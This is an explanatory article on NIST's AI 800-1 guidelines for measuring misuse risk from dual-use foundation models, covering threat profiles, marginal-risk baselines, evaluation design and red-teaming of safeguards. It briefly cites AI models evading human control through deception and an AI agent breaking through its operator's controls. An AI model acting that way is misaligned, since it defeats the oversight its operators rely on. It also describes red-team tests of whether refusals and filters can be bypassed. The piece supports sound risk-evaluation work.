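# How NIST's guidance on dual-use foundation models recommends measuring misuse risk

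## What NIST AI 800-1 is and what it asks developers to measure

NIST AI 800-1 is a set of voluntary US government guidelines, written mainly for companies that build large general-purpose AI models. It addresses the risk that someone deliberately uses such a model to harm public safety or national security, for instance to help develop a biological weapon, attack computer networks or produce child sexual abuse material. The guidelines cover work from planning a model to monitoring it after release. Much of the guidance is about using tests to measure how much a model would help a malicious user and how well its safeguards work.

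The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US Department of Commerce agency responsible for measurement and technology standards. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) mentions its atomic clocks, which keep the country's official time, and its role in setting data encryption standards. NIST's AI Safety Institute wrote the guidelines, releasing a first draft in July 2024 and a second, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January 2025. The institute did this work under two instructions from President Biden. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 told the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines for red-teaming (structured adversarial testing) of AI models. A national security memorandum of October 2024 told the institute to advise developers on how to test for and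 manage risks.

The institute has changed its name twice since. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a move away from "safety". By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order had by then directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* dates the order to September 2026. CAISSI evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, it also plays a role in the administration's framework for testing them before deployment.

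Public comment on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, the last event in the timeline of Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, which lists no final version. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a new draft with a narrower subject, on which CAISSI asked for comment on 24 November 2026. "Uplift" is the help a model gives people with a task.

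### The models and the risk in question

The institute took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from Executive Order 14110. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (without labels supplied by people), and suits a wide range of uses. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health and safety. The order gives three examples of what such performance could do:

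- substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enable powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities;
- permit the evasion of human control or oversight through deception.

The definition depends on a model's performance at dangerous tasks as well as its parameter count, so a developer has to test the model or compare it with similar ones to learn whether the guidelines apply. Because the definition also covers models that could easily be modified to perform such tasks, testing only the version customers will receive is not enough. Under the U.S. AI Safety Institute's glossary, a model still meets the definition if the developer ships it with technical safeguards intended to keep users from accessing its unsafe capabilities.

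The guidelines exclude accidental harm. They also exclude AI models that are not foundation models, although NIST notes that people can misuse many smaller, specialised models too. A separate document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), covers cases in which an AI agent (a model equipped with tools to act on its own) breaks through its operator's controls without anyone directing it to. NIST's CAISI wrote that document with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

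Misuse risk is the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm. The second draft's glossary adds NIST's general definition of risk as a composite of the probability that a harm occurs and the magnitude of that harm. The guidelines count only a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what malicious actors could do without it. A test of what a model can do is only one input to an estimate of the probability and magnitude of harm.

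### Why the model alone does not determine the risk

According to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a model's capabilities alone do not determine its misuse risk, because harming public safety often requires a malicious actor to complete several tasks in succession, and a model helps with only some of them. The others may require physical infrastructure, a means of distribution or complicated work in the physical world. The actor may also already have better tools for the purpose than a foundation model. Existing controls, such as those on physical dual-use materials, may affect the outcome much more than the model's capabilities do.

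The institute gives no formula, but a simple calculation shows how the chances of success at each step of an attack combine. Suppose an attacker must succeed at four independent steps, with a one in two chance at each of the first three and a one in fifty chance at the last. The chance of completing the attack is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 1 in 400. A model that made the first three steps certain would raise this to 1 in 50, while a model that only raised the last step to one in two would raise it to 1 in 16. The second model would be more dangerous, even though the first would score far higher on tests that covered all four steps equally.

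So a high test score can overstate the risk, and a model with an unremarkable score can still help with the step that had been stopping people. The calculation also leaves out how many people try. The institute asks developers to consider this separately, along with the actors' motives and resources and society's readiness to defend itself, none of which a test of the model can reveal.

### Seven objectives, and the place of measurement among them

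The second draft arranges its advice under seven objectives:

1. **Identify potential misuse risk.** Before training a model, the developer forecasts its capabilities from similar models already in use, describes who might misuse it and how (the "threat profiles"), and estimates the likelihood and impact of harm.
2. **Plan to manage misuse risk.** The developer decides which protective measures each anticipated capability would require and sets aside the time and resources for them.
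3. **Protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary.** Where theft would add to the risk, the developer secures the model and its weights (the trained parameters) against intruders and insiders.
4. **Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments.** The developer tests what the model can do and whether its safeguards withstand attack.
5. **Mitigate misuse risk before deployments.** The developer puts safeguards in place, assesses the risk that remains and chooses how, or whether yet, to release the model.
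6. **Monitor and respond to misuse.** After release the developer looks for misuse, prepares for incidents and gives outside researchers a protected way to report flaws.
7. **Disclose misuse risk management practices.** The developer publishes regular reports on its methods and results and shares verified reports of misuse.

Objective 4 covers measurement in the narrow sense and has two practices. Practice 4.1 is to evaluate how well the model performs tasks relevant to misuse. Practice 4.2 is to red-team the safeguards, testing whether a malicious actor could get past the refusals, filters and access limits that restrict use of those capabilities. The two results can differ, because a highly capable model may have strong safeguards and a moderately capable one may have safeguards that anyone can defeat.

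Both practices depend on Objectives 1 and 5. Practice 4.1 directs the developer to test the specific capabilities identified in its earlier risk assessment under Objective 1, so a misuse that nobody thought of at that stage will probably go untested. Under Objective 5, the developer combines the test results with evidence from similar models to estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and modifies or delays the release if it cannot manage that risk adequately. If the forecast under Objective 1 is uncertain, the developer has reason to test more often during development, and if it adds safeguards after a bad result, it should consider red-teaming again with them in place.

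Each objective is a target outcome, supported by practices, recommendations and documentation. Practices are suggested ways to reach the outcome, recommendations describe how to carry out a practice well, and documentation gives examples of records that could show whether and how the developer did so. In Practice 4.2, for example, one recommendation is to compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant threat actor. The matching documentation describes the team's composition, expertise, resources, access and time.

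The U.S. AI Safety Institute intends only the objectives to apply generally. It accepts that a practice may not suit every context and that other methods may work as well. A developer that uses another method can document it in similar detail and explain why it matches or exceeds the suggested one. The institute adds in a footnote that some objectives may not be fully achievable with current science, in which case the practices only help a developer move towards them. This flexibility is sensible in a young field, but it means two companies could both claim to follow the guidelines after running quite different tests. Outsiders would have to judge how thorough each evaluation was mainly from the companies' documentation, if they share it.

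### What changed between the two drafts

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main revisions: a new appendix on ways to measure misuse risk, another on chemical and biological misuse, a third on cyber misuse, more emphasis on marginal risk, advice suited to developers of open models, and material for other companies in the AI supply chain. The second draft also rewords Objective 4, but the list omits this change, which is visible only by comparing that draft with the first, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024).

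| Point in Objective 4 | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Predicted risks, as evidence of actual misuse risk in the world | Capabilities related to misuse, to help quantify risk |
| When to test capabilities | No schedule | During training, after training, and once the model is part of a larger system |
| Comparison with an existing model | Can replace separate tests if the two models are similar enough | Helps to relate test results to what happened in the world |
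| Effort to bring out the model's abilities | Test "reasonably optimized" systems, assuming an attacker who has the weights | Maximise performance through prompts, added software, further training or other means |
| Question for the red team | Before calling misuse unlikely, verify that the team is unable to achieve it | Evaluate whether the team can achieve it |
| Membership of the red team | External experts, meaningfully independent of the developer | People able to succeed at the task; independence is one factor among several |
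| Lifetime of red-team results | State the period for which they apply | Consider what may become public about defeating the safeguards |
| Record of the red team's work | Includes a summary of the strategies it tried | Includes the team's own interpretation of the outcome |

The second draft's guidance on capability testing is mostly more demanding than the first's. Under the first draft, a developer could compare a new model with an older one whose misuse risks were known, and rely on the older model's results if the two performed similarly across a broad range of evaluations. This saves money, but it fails when the new model has improved at a dangerous task that the broad evaluations miss. The second draft moves such comparisons mainly to the forecasting stage, and within Objective 4 uses them to check test results against experience. It also adds advice to consult relevant experts when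 designing evaluations and to take into account that some methods are immature. However, Practice 4.1 no longer explicitly calls for assessing what an attacker could do with access to the model's weights, although Practice 4.2 still covers that level of access.

The institute also removed "capability of concern" from the glossary. It had used the term for a capability that risks enabling seriously harmful behaviour. The change fits the greater emphasis on marginal risk, because under that approach whether a capability is worrying depends on what malicious actors could already do.

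On red-teaming, the second draft largely moves the other way. The first draft put the burden of proof on developers, who could claim that attackers were unlikely to succeed only if a well-resourced team had tried and failed. The second draft treats the same exercise as an open inquiry, and Practice 4.2 does not specify what to conclude from either result. Objective 5 keeps part of the burden, since developers should still establish evidence that safeguards work before relying on them, but it no longer describes that evidence as "reliable".

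Some additions to Practice 4.2 make it more specific. The red team should have a performance metric, and developers should consider testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product. If the team attempts a safer proxy task in place of the harmful one, the proxy should be at least as easy as the real task. If it were harder, the team's failure at it would not suggest that the real task was also out of reach.

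Two deletions probably matter more. The second draft no longer asks developers to state how long a red-team result should count, though it still explains that results become outdated as published methods of defeating safeguards spread. The other deletion is outside Objective 4 but directly affects it. In July 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to define a risk threshold for each threat profile in advance, so that they could compare their measurements with it. The second draft instead asks them to match anticipated capabilities with protective measures and to consider the risk in light of the organisation's own tolerances. A developer can follow that advice fully and still have no fixed level of risk to compare its results with.

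## Defining the threat and the baseline before any test

Even a developer that sets no risk threshold in advance needs a baseline for its test results. The guidelines count only marginal risk, so the baseline is what malicious actors could do without the model. Objective 1 calls for developers to prepare this baseline before training begins by forecasting capabilities (Practice 1.1), writing threat profiles (1.2) and assessing risk (1.3).

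### Forecasting from models already in use

Developers cannot test a model before it exists, so Practice 1.1 recommends using evidence from proxy models, which are deployed models with capabilities similar to those they expect of the new one. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends prioritizing proxies that many people use and researchers have studied. The developer gathers evidence on how often people misuse the proxy, how useful it is for harmful or dual-use work, and how well its safeguards hold up. It then records how it expects the new model to differ.

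The expected difference is the hardest part to estimate. Models with more parameters, training data and computing power often perform better, but the institute warns that these quantities predict particular capabilities only imprecisely. A company building the most capable model so far also has no close proxy for it. As a partial remedy, the institute suggests looking at less similar models too. If a weaker model already presents a misuse risk, the developer should prioritize measuring that risk in the stronger one. During training, experts can also experiment with partly trained versions and may find misuses that nobody forecast.

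A proxy's record can also mislead, because an absence of reported misuse may only mean that nobody was in a position to see it. This is especially likely with open models, whose weights anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developers of such models do not, by default, observe how people use them.

### Building a threat profile

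In the second draft's glossary, a threat profile has four parts: the malicious task, the actor, the way the actor would use the model, and the mechanism by which harm would follow. An invented example might read:

- Task: trick employees of medium-sized companies into paying false invoices.
- Actor: a fraud group of five people with some money and ordinary computer skills, who write the victims' language badly.
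- Use of the model: gather public information about employees and write a different email to each one.
- Mechanism of harm: an employee believes the email and sends money to an account the group controls.

Practice 1.2 also recommends identifying the chain of tasks that leads to the harm and the relevance of the model's capabilities to each task.

| Task in the chain | Could the model help? | What else affects success |
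|---|---|---|
| Find the employees who approve payments | Yes, by sorting public information | How much companies publish about their staff |
| Write a convincing email to each of them | Yes, a great deal | The group's own skills, or a writer it could hire |
| Get the email past filters | Perhaps, by varying the wording | The quality of the filters |
| Answer questions until the employee pays | Yes | Staff training, and rules that require a second approval |
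| Receive the money and move it on | Very little | Bank checks, and the group's accomplices |

A test of how persuasively the model writes would cover the second task and part of the fourth. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, use a similar example to separate the harmful use, the initial harm and the eventual impact. A criminal uses a model to write spear-phishing messages (fraudulent emails aimed at particular people), gains access to an arms manufacturer's files and sells them to a foreign state. Defenders can act at each stage by making staff contact details harder to find, training staff to recognise such emails, or planting false documents on the server to make stolen files less useful. The risk from a model can therefore fall even if the model does not change, which is one reason the second draft advises updating risk estimates when conditions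 outside the developer change.

One capability may need several profiles. The institute's example is automated vulnerability discovery, which a criminal organisation and a state might use differently. In phishing, a foreign intelligence service might want documents from one official, while the fraud group wants payments from hundreds of companies. The intelligence service probably employs people who write the target's language well, so a model that greatly helped the fraud group might be of little use to it.

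NIST advises developers to base their profiles on real data, case studies or expert opinion. It also advises them to record why they think the list is broad enough and how they will add to it. NIST sets no minimum number of profiles and no standard list that every developer must cover, so the quality of this step depends heavily on whom the developer consults.

### Risk with the model and risk without it

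For each profile, Practice 1.3 calls for an estimate of the likelihood and impact of harm, in numbers where possible. Besides the number of actors and their motives, the developer considers whether the model would make their activity cheaper, more frequent or more effective. It then assesses the marginal risk, which is a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without the model

Deciding what "without the model" means is difficult. Malicious actors who lack the new model still have search engines, existing software, AI models that other companies have already released, and experts they can hire or recruit. They also face existing defences, such as email filters and bank checks. Estimates of risk with and without the model should both account for these defences, because they will still be there after the model's release.

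The institute cites Kapoor and colleagues' framework for this assessment. They designed it for open models, but its six steps suit other models too:

1. Identify the threat, including the actors, their resources and their method.
2. Establish how much of this harm already occurs without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk, given those defences.
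5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to any new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For the fraud group, the second step would draw on current losses from false invoices and the third on filters and payment rules. Kapoor and colleagues note that email filters can detect spear phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. If so, better writing alone might add less risk than a writing test would suggest. The fifth step matters because defenders can adapt. Companies might start confirming every new bank account by telephone, which would shrink the advantage the model first gave the group.

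Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. The study of spear phishing, for example, identified the threat but did not address existing defences. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, but it cannot show by itself that open models increase the risk. In their own analysis of two cases, they found little marginal risk from automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, partly because attackers already had tools for it and defenders could use the same models. They found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and effective defences were hard to find. The finding on software vulnerabilities describes early 2024 and should not be used as a current assessment. They also assumed that improving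 models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Even a careful assessment can produce very different results depending on the baseline. As an invented example, suppose fraud groups with the new model would commit 60 successful frauds a year, each costing the victim $50,000.

| What the groups have without the new model | Frauds a year without it | Frauds the new model adds | Losses it adds |
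|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and ordinary software | 20 | 40 | $2,000,000 |
| The same tools and a hired writer | 35 | 25 | $1,250,000 |
| Last year's AI models | 55 | 5 | $250,000 |

The model and the criminals are the same in every row, yet the largest result is eight times the smallest.

Assumptions about defences matter as much. Suppose the table already allows for email filters that stop nine in ten of the groups' attempts, whoever wrote the emails. Assessors who ignored the filters would count 600 frauds with the model and 200 with web search, overstating the difference tenfold. But if the model's emails were good enough that filters stopped only eight in ten, there would be 120 frauds with the model, which is 100 more than with web search instead of 40 more.

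A developer should also ask whether the groups can use last year's models. A company may offer a model only through its own service, with safeguards that refuse requests to write fraudulent emails. The model belongs in the baseline if those safeguards fail easily, but hardly does if they work. Kapoor and colleagues similarly argue that comparing open models with closed ones requires checking how well the closed models' safeguards work, since they can fail too.

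### The case for comparing with what already exists

The strongest practical reason to use current tools as the baseline is that doing so shows what a decision would change. In the example, a developer that withheld its new model would prevent five frauds a year, because the groups would continue with last year's models. The figure of 40 does not measure the effect of that choice. Withholding the model would also deny it to everyone with a legitimate use for it.

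Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than absolute risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider the marginal approach sensible in general because catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on context for reliable absolute estimates. *MARIA* (2025) defends comparative assessment on similar grounds, though it deals with AI systems that replace an existing process, such as human review, rather than with misuse. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model does more than match the effectiveness of existing tools. For open models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the added risk as minimal if the model only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible,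 but warns that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with such baselines.

### Small increases and a rising total

The main objection to using existing models as the baseline is that the baseline rises with every release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models available. Under a post-AI baseline, each model may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

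Suppose the new model is the eighth in a series, and each model added five frauds a year to the previous total. If every developer tolerates an increase of up to ten, all eight models pass, even though together they raise the total from 20 to 60 frauds a year.

Someone could recover the full rise of 40 by adding up the eight increases, but only if the developers measured them in the same units from matching baselines, which they do not. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that companies use marginal risk inconsistently, with no shared baseline. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that most frameworks compare new models with existing AI rather than with people or non-AI tools, and warns that this can gradually normalise intolerable risks.

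*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites as a parallel GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation that requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Because GAMAB does not permit even a small increase in danger, small increases cannot accumulate. A new railway signalling system also usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model often joins the models already in use.

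*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparison with other models can be useful but opposes relying on it alone. Open models make relying on it a bigger problem. The baseline may fall if a company withdraws a closed model, but an open release raises it permanently because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The release's effect may also grow as users modify the model or remove its safeguards.

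The forum post *marginal risk is bs* goes further, rejecting marginal risk as an institutional concept that justifies unacceptable risk-taking. It points out that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's share of the total risk should not be very small. The post is about catastrophe from AI development, so it bears only indirectly on the misuse of a single model.

### Developers that take competitors into account

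By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the overall risk. It promised to acknowledge that overall risk and to press the US government for regulation. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had a similar clause with tighter conditions. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the competitor's release, judge that changing its own requirements did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards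 more protective than the competitor's.

The other four were less direct. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 allowed weaker security for a model whose capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of less secure public models. The remaining three frameworks dated from February 2025. Microsoft's compared a new model with available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon's referred to existing tools, which might include other models. Meta's reserved its critical threshold for cases in which a threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, that wording would exclude two equally dangerous models from different companies, because the scenario could occur with either one.

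Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case of a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine could argue that its own failure to protect the worker made no difference, but some courts would hold all of them liable.

They also doubt that a company can determine what such a clause requires it to know, which is what a competitor's model can do and how good its safeguards are, often from incomplete public information. This is hard even when the model is the company's own. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025 before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold for them.

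Even if the facts are accurate, lowering safeguards leaves the total misuse risk unchanged only under certain conditions. In the phishing example, the fraud group would have to know about the competitor's less protected model, find it easy to switch to, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. They object to using competitors' models as a baseline, not to marginal risk itself, and they report that the Frontier Model Forum has itself warned of "risk creep".

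### What the second draft leaves open

The second draft does not settle the dispute. Practice 1.3 lists existing models among the alternative tools a developer should account for, which points towards a post-AI baseline, but it sets no date for that baseline and does not address repeated small increases. Its suggested records include a risk assessment for each threat profile and, where relevant, a comparison of past predictions with how proxy models actually behaved, but they do not explicitly include the baseline.

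Misuse of a proxy model can, oddly, both raise and lower the estimated risk of a new one. Under Practice 1.1, if fraud groups already make heavy use of last year's model, that is evidence that they could misuse the new one as well. Under Practice 1.3, last year's model is also a tool the groups already have, so it lowers the risk attributed to its successor. In the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, the amount of analysis needed also depends on existing models. Detailed threat profiles are necessary mainly when a model may advance the frontier of what malicious actors can do, so a developer slightly behind its competitors could often rely on a simpler comparison.

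Reporting both baselines would remove much of the disagreement, because they serve different purposes. The increase over current tools helps a developer decide about one release. The increase since a fixed date shows a government, or the industry as a whole, how far total risk has risen. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* more modestly recommends that developers specify which baseline they use, be more open about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

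A fixed baseline is feasible, at least for some harms. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each scenario without language models, from historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, then adds the models' effect. These baseline estimates will become less reliable over time because criminals and defenders change their methods for reasons unrelated to AI. They are likely to be weakest for rare attacks with little historical data.

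The developer has to choose the baseline before it designs its tests. In an experiment that compares people who have a model with people who do not, the baseline is the set of tools available to the second group. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, such studies of weapons and cyber risks typically compare a model with internet search. If the second group has only a search engine, the experiment cannot show how much the new model adds to last year's, however many people take part.

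## Choosing a test and knowing what its result can show

After writing its threat profiles and choosing a baseline, a developer has to decide which tests to run. It can seldom test the harmful task itself, because making a dangerous substance or harming real people would be unacceptable even as an experiment. Most tests therefore use a substitute task, and the developer has to work out what the result shows about the real one. The U.S. AI Safety Institute sorts the available tests along five dimensions in Appendix C of the second draft.

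| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Environment | Question and answer; question and answer with tools; computer system; interaction with people; physical world; simulation |
| Grading | Known correct answer; judgement against a rubric (a written marking guide); effect on the environment |
| Role of the model | Does the task alone; helps a person do it |
| Conclusion allowed | Absolute; relative to another model or to people |
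| Relation to the misuse task | Close match; safe proxy; subtask; similar skills; simpler task |

Test environments range from cheap and artificial to expensive and realistic. In the simplest, the model answers fixed questions, as in most public benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Giving the model tools, such as biology software or the ability to run code, brings the test closer to real use. In a computer environment, the model acts on a system, such as by trying to break into a server. In a test with human interaction, a biosecurity expert might pose as a malicious user and grade the replies. In a physical test, the model might advise someone carrying out a laboratory procedure. If that costs too much, the person can follow the advice in a virtual-reality laboratory instead.

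Grading against a known answer is quick but suits only some questions. An expert with a rubric can judge whether a set of instructions would be useful to a malicious actor. Another AI model can do this grading, but it may add its own errors. Grading by effect means checking whether the software ran or the laboratory procedure worked.

The institute calls a test of people working with a model an "uplift study". It considers such a study the only directly meaningful measure when the work can't be neatly divided between the model and the person.

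The relation to the misuse task is easiest to see with an example. For the fraud group that sends false invoices, the five options might be:

- Close match: an authorised phishing exercise against the staff of a company that has agreed to it.
- Safe proxy: the same kind of email, sent to volunteers who handle pretend money.
- Subtask: finding out which employees approve payments.
- Similar skills: writing persuasive sales emails.
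- Simpler task: writing a correct business email in the victim's language.

A test may support an absolute conclusion about how much harm the model could enable in the world, or only a relative conclusion that the model does better or worse than another model or a group of people. The developer can choose the test's environment, grading and task, but the conclusion it can draw depends mostly on how closely the test resembles the misuse.

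The institute presents the list as incomplete and expects it to change. NIST has since drafted NIST AI 200-2, a general method organisations can use to design their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

### Three tests on the five dimensions

A multiple-choice biology benchmark, a "capture the flag" hacking puzzle and a laboratory study differ in almost every way. In the puzzle, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. In one laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could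 also use leading AI models.

| Dimension | Multiple-choice biology benchmark | Capture-the-flag puzzle | Laboratory study with novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Question and answer | Computer system | Physical world, with human interaction |
| Grading | Known answer | Effect: did the model obtain the flag? | Effect: did the procedure work? |
| Role of the model | Works alone | Usually works alone | Helps a person |
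| Conclusion allowed | Relative | Relative | Absolute, for the part of the misuse it covers |
| Relation to the misuse task | Simpler, or similar skills | Similar skills | Safe proxy or subtask |

Some of these entries depend on how the test is designed and run. The U.S. AI Safety Institute says competition puzzles support only relative conclusions, because they are smaller and simpler than real software and are designed to be solvable and entertaining. An evaluator can instead hide a flag in a realistic copy of a company network. That test is scored the same way, but it is much closer to a real attack and may support an absolute conclusion. If a person uses the model to solve the puzzle, the test becomes an uplift study.

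Hong and colleagues gave participants in their study a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. A malicious novice would have to obtain both, so the study provides little evidence about that step.

### Why a failure can reveal more than a success

If a model cannot do a task that is easier than a harmful one, or a step that the harmful one requires, it probably cannot do the harmful task either. The U.S. AI Safety Institute accordingly treats weak performance on a subtask as a strong indication that a model will do badly at the whole task. It does not claim that strong performance on a subtask indicates success at the whole, since the model may still fail at the rest of what the harmful task involves.

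The difference can be put in numbers. In an invented example, a developer starts with a 20% estimate that its model can do a certain harmful task. It runs an easier test that 98% of models with the harmful ability would pass, along with 60% of models without it. If the model fails, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate:

(0.20 × 0.02) ÷ (0.20 × 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.40) = about 1%

If the model passes, the same calculation gives 29%, which changes the estimate by only nine percentage points, whereas a failure leaves little doubt. The table also includes two cases in which the test works less well.

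| Test | Models with the harmful ability that pass | Models without it that pass | Estimate after a failure | Estimate after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task, run well | 98% | 60% | 1% | 29% |
| Same task, run with poor prompts | 70% | 40% | 11% | 30% |
| Same task, when nearly every model passes | 98% | 97% | 14% | 20% |

This is why the institute suggests, in Practice 4.1, starting with automated or otherwise inexpensive tests to indicate that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, and moving to more costly and precise ones if the results are unclear or worrying. The trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, would have taken almost 24,000 hours of participants' time with full attendance, whereas a model can answer multiple-choice questions without any participants.

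A test that does not bring out the model's best performance can weaken the inference from a failure, as the second row of the table illustrates. So can a wrong judgement about which task is easier. Experts usually judge difficulty by what people find hard, which can differ from what is hard for models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed models' scores. Few people who could solve the original problem would have trouble with the new names.

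Failing a subtask also shows only that the model can't do the whole job alone. The fraud group can hire a writer for a step the model does badly and still use the model for the rest. If the threat profile has the model assisting a person, the developer has to ask whether the actor could complete the failed step some other way. If so, the failure is weak evidence of safety.

### When models start to pass

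Cheap tests become less useful for ruling out risk as models improve. In the last row of the table, almost every model passes, so a pass does not change the estimate. A failure is also weaker evidence of low risk than before, because it is more likely to be an accident. Researchers call a test "saturated" when scores are so close to the maximum that they can barely improve. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes standard benchmarks as quickly reaching this point.

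In a January 2025 appendix on chemical and biological misuse, the U.S. AI Safety Institute had already warned that tasks simpler than the misuse itself often have "limited utility" because leading models often match human experts on them. It made an exception for designing chemical or biological agents and testing them by computer, where simpler tasks could still be informative. The warning is hard to reconcile with Practice 4.1, because the developers with the most reason to screen for danger are those with the most capable models, which are also the most likely to do well on simple screening tests.

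Saturation also makes comparisons between models unreliable. If one model scores 97% and another 98%, an evaluator can't tell whether the second is slightly better or far better, because neither could have scored much higher. The institute's appendix on cyber misuse therefore recommends tests that leave room for higher scores and include several levels of difficulty. An evaluator can vary the difficulty by telling the model more or less about the vulnerability it has to exploit, and can compare the difficulty of puzzles by how long human experts take to solve them.

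Harder questions leave room for scores to rise, but they can defeat the purpose of a cheap test. A model's failure rules out the misuse only if the test is no harder than the misuse. A useful screening test must therefore be hard enough that harmless models fail it and easy enough that dangerous ones pass. The closer a model comes to being able to do the harmful task, the narrower that range becomes, until the only informative tests are about as hard as the misuse itself, and these are often the expensive tests the developer hoped to avoid.

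### Clearing model B by comparing it with model A

Developers can also avoid expensive testing by comparing their model with a better-understood one. In an example from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, researchers have tested model A in laboratory uplift studies and know how much it helps people synthesise viruses. Instead of running such a study, the developer of model B tests it with questions about laboratory troubleshooting, finds that it performs significantly worse than A, and concludes that B presents a manageable risk. The institute considers this method especially valuable for organisations with limited resources.

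As written, the example does not quite work. The institute supposes that the studies found A to provide "sufficient uplift" for viral synthesis, which most naturally means enough help to matter. B's lower score would then suggest only that B helps less than A. If 5% of novices succeeded with the internet alone and 25% with A, the figure for B might be 7% or 22%, and the developer could not tell which from the question scores. The developer would also need laboratory results for several models, to learn how quickly laboratory success falls as scores fall.

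The conclusion follows more easily if the studies found A's help too small to matter, since B's would probably be even smaller. It could also follow if A were freely available and the developer counted only what B adds to it. The second argument relies on existing models as the baseline, so it doesn't limit the total risk.

Even in its best form, the comparison rests on several assumptions:

- The questions test the abilities that determined how useful A was in the laboratory.
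- B has no advantage that the questions miss. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 60% of participants with AI models uploaded images for analysis. A text-only benchmark would not detect that B was better at reading photographs.
- The developer worked as hard to get good answers from B as from A.
- A did not see the questions during training. If it did, its score is too high, and B looks weaker by comparison than it is.
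- The people in the laboratory study resembled the actors in B's threat profile.
- The difference in scores is larger than chance would produce.

The last assumption is the easiest to check. Suppose A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and B answers 52. Treating the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100 + 0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 100) = about 0.07

or seven percentage points. The gap of eight points is barely larger than that, so it could easily be luck. With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, the standard error would be about two points and the gap would be convincing.

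The method cannot give a developer the upper limit it needs on the risk from a model that outscores all its predecessors. If B scores higher than A, the same reasoning suggests only that B helps at least as much as A. A reassuring laboratory result for A does not show that B is safe, because B may have gained the ability that A lacked. The leading developer therefore has to test its own model more directly, and others can then use the result for weaker models.

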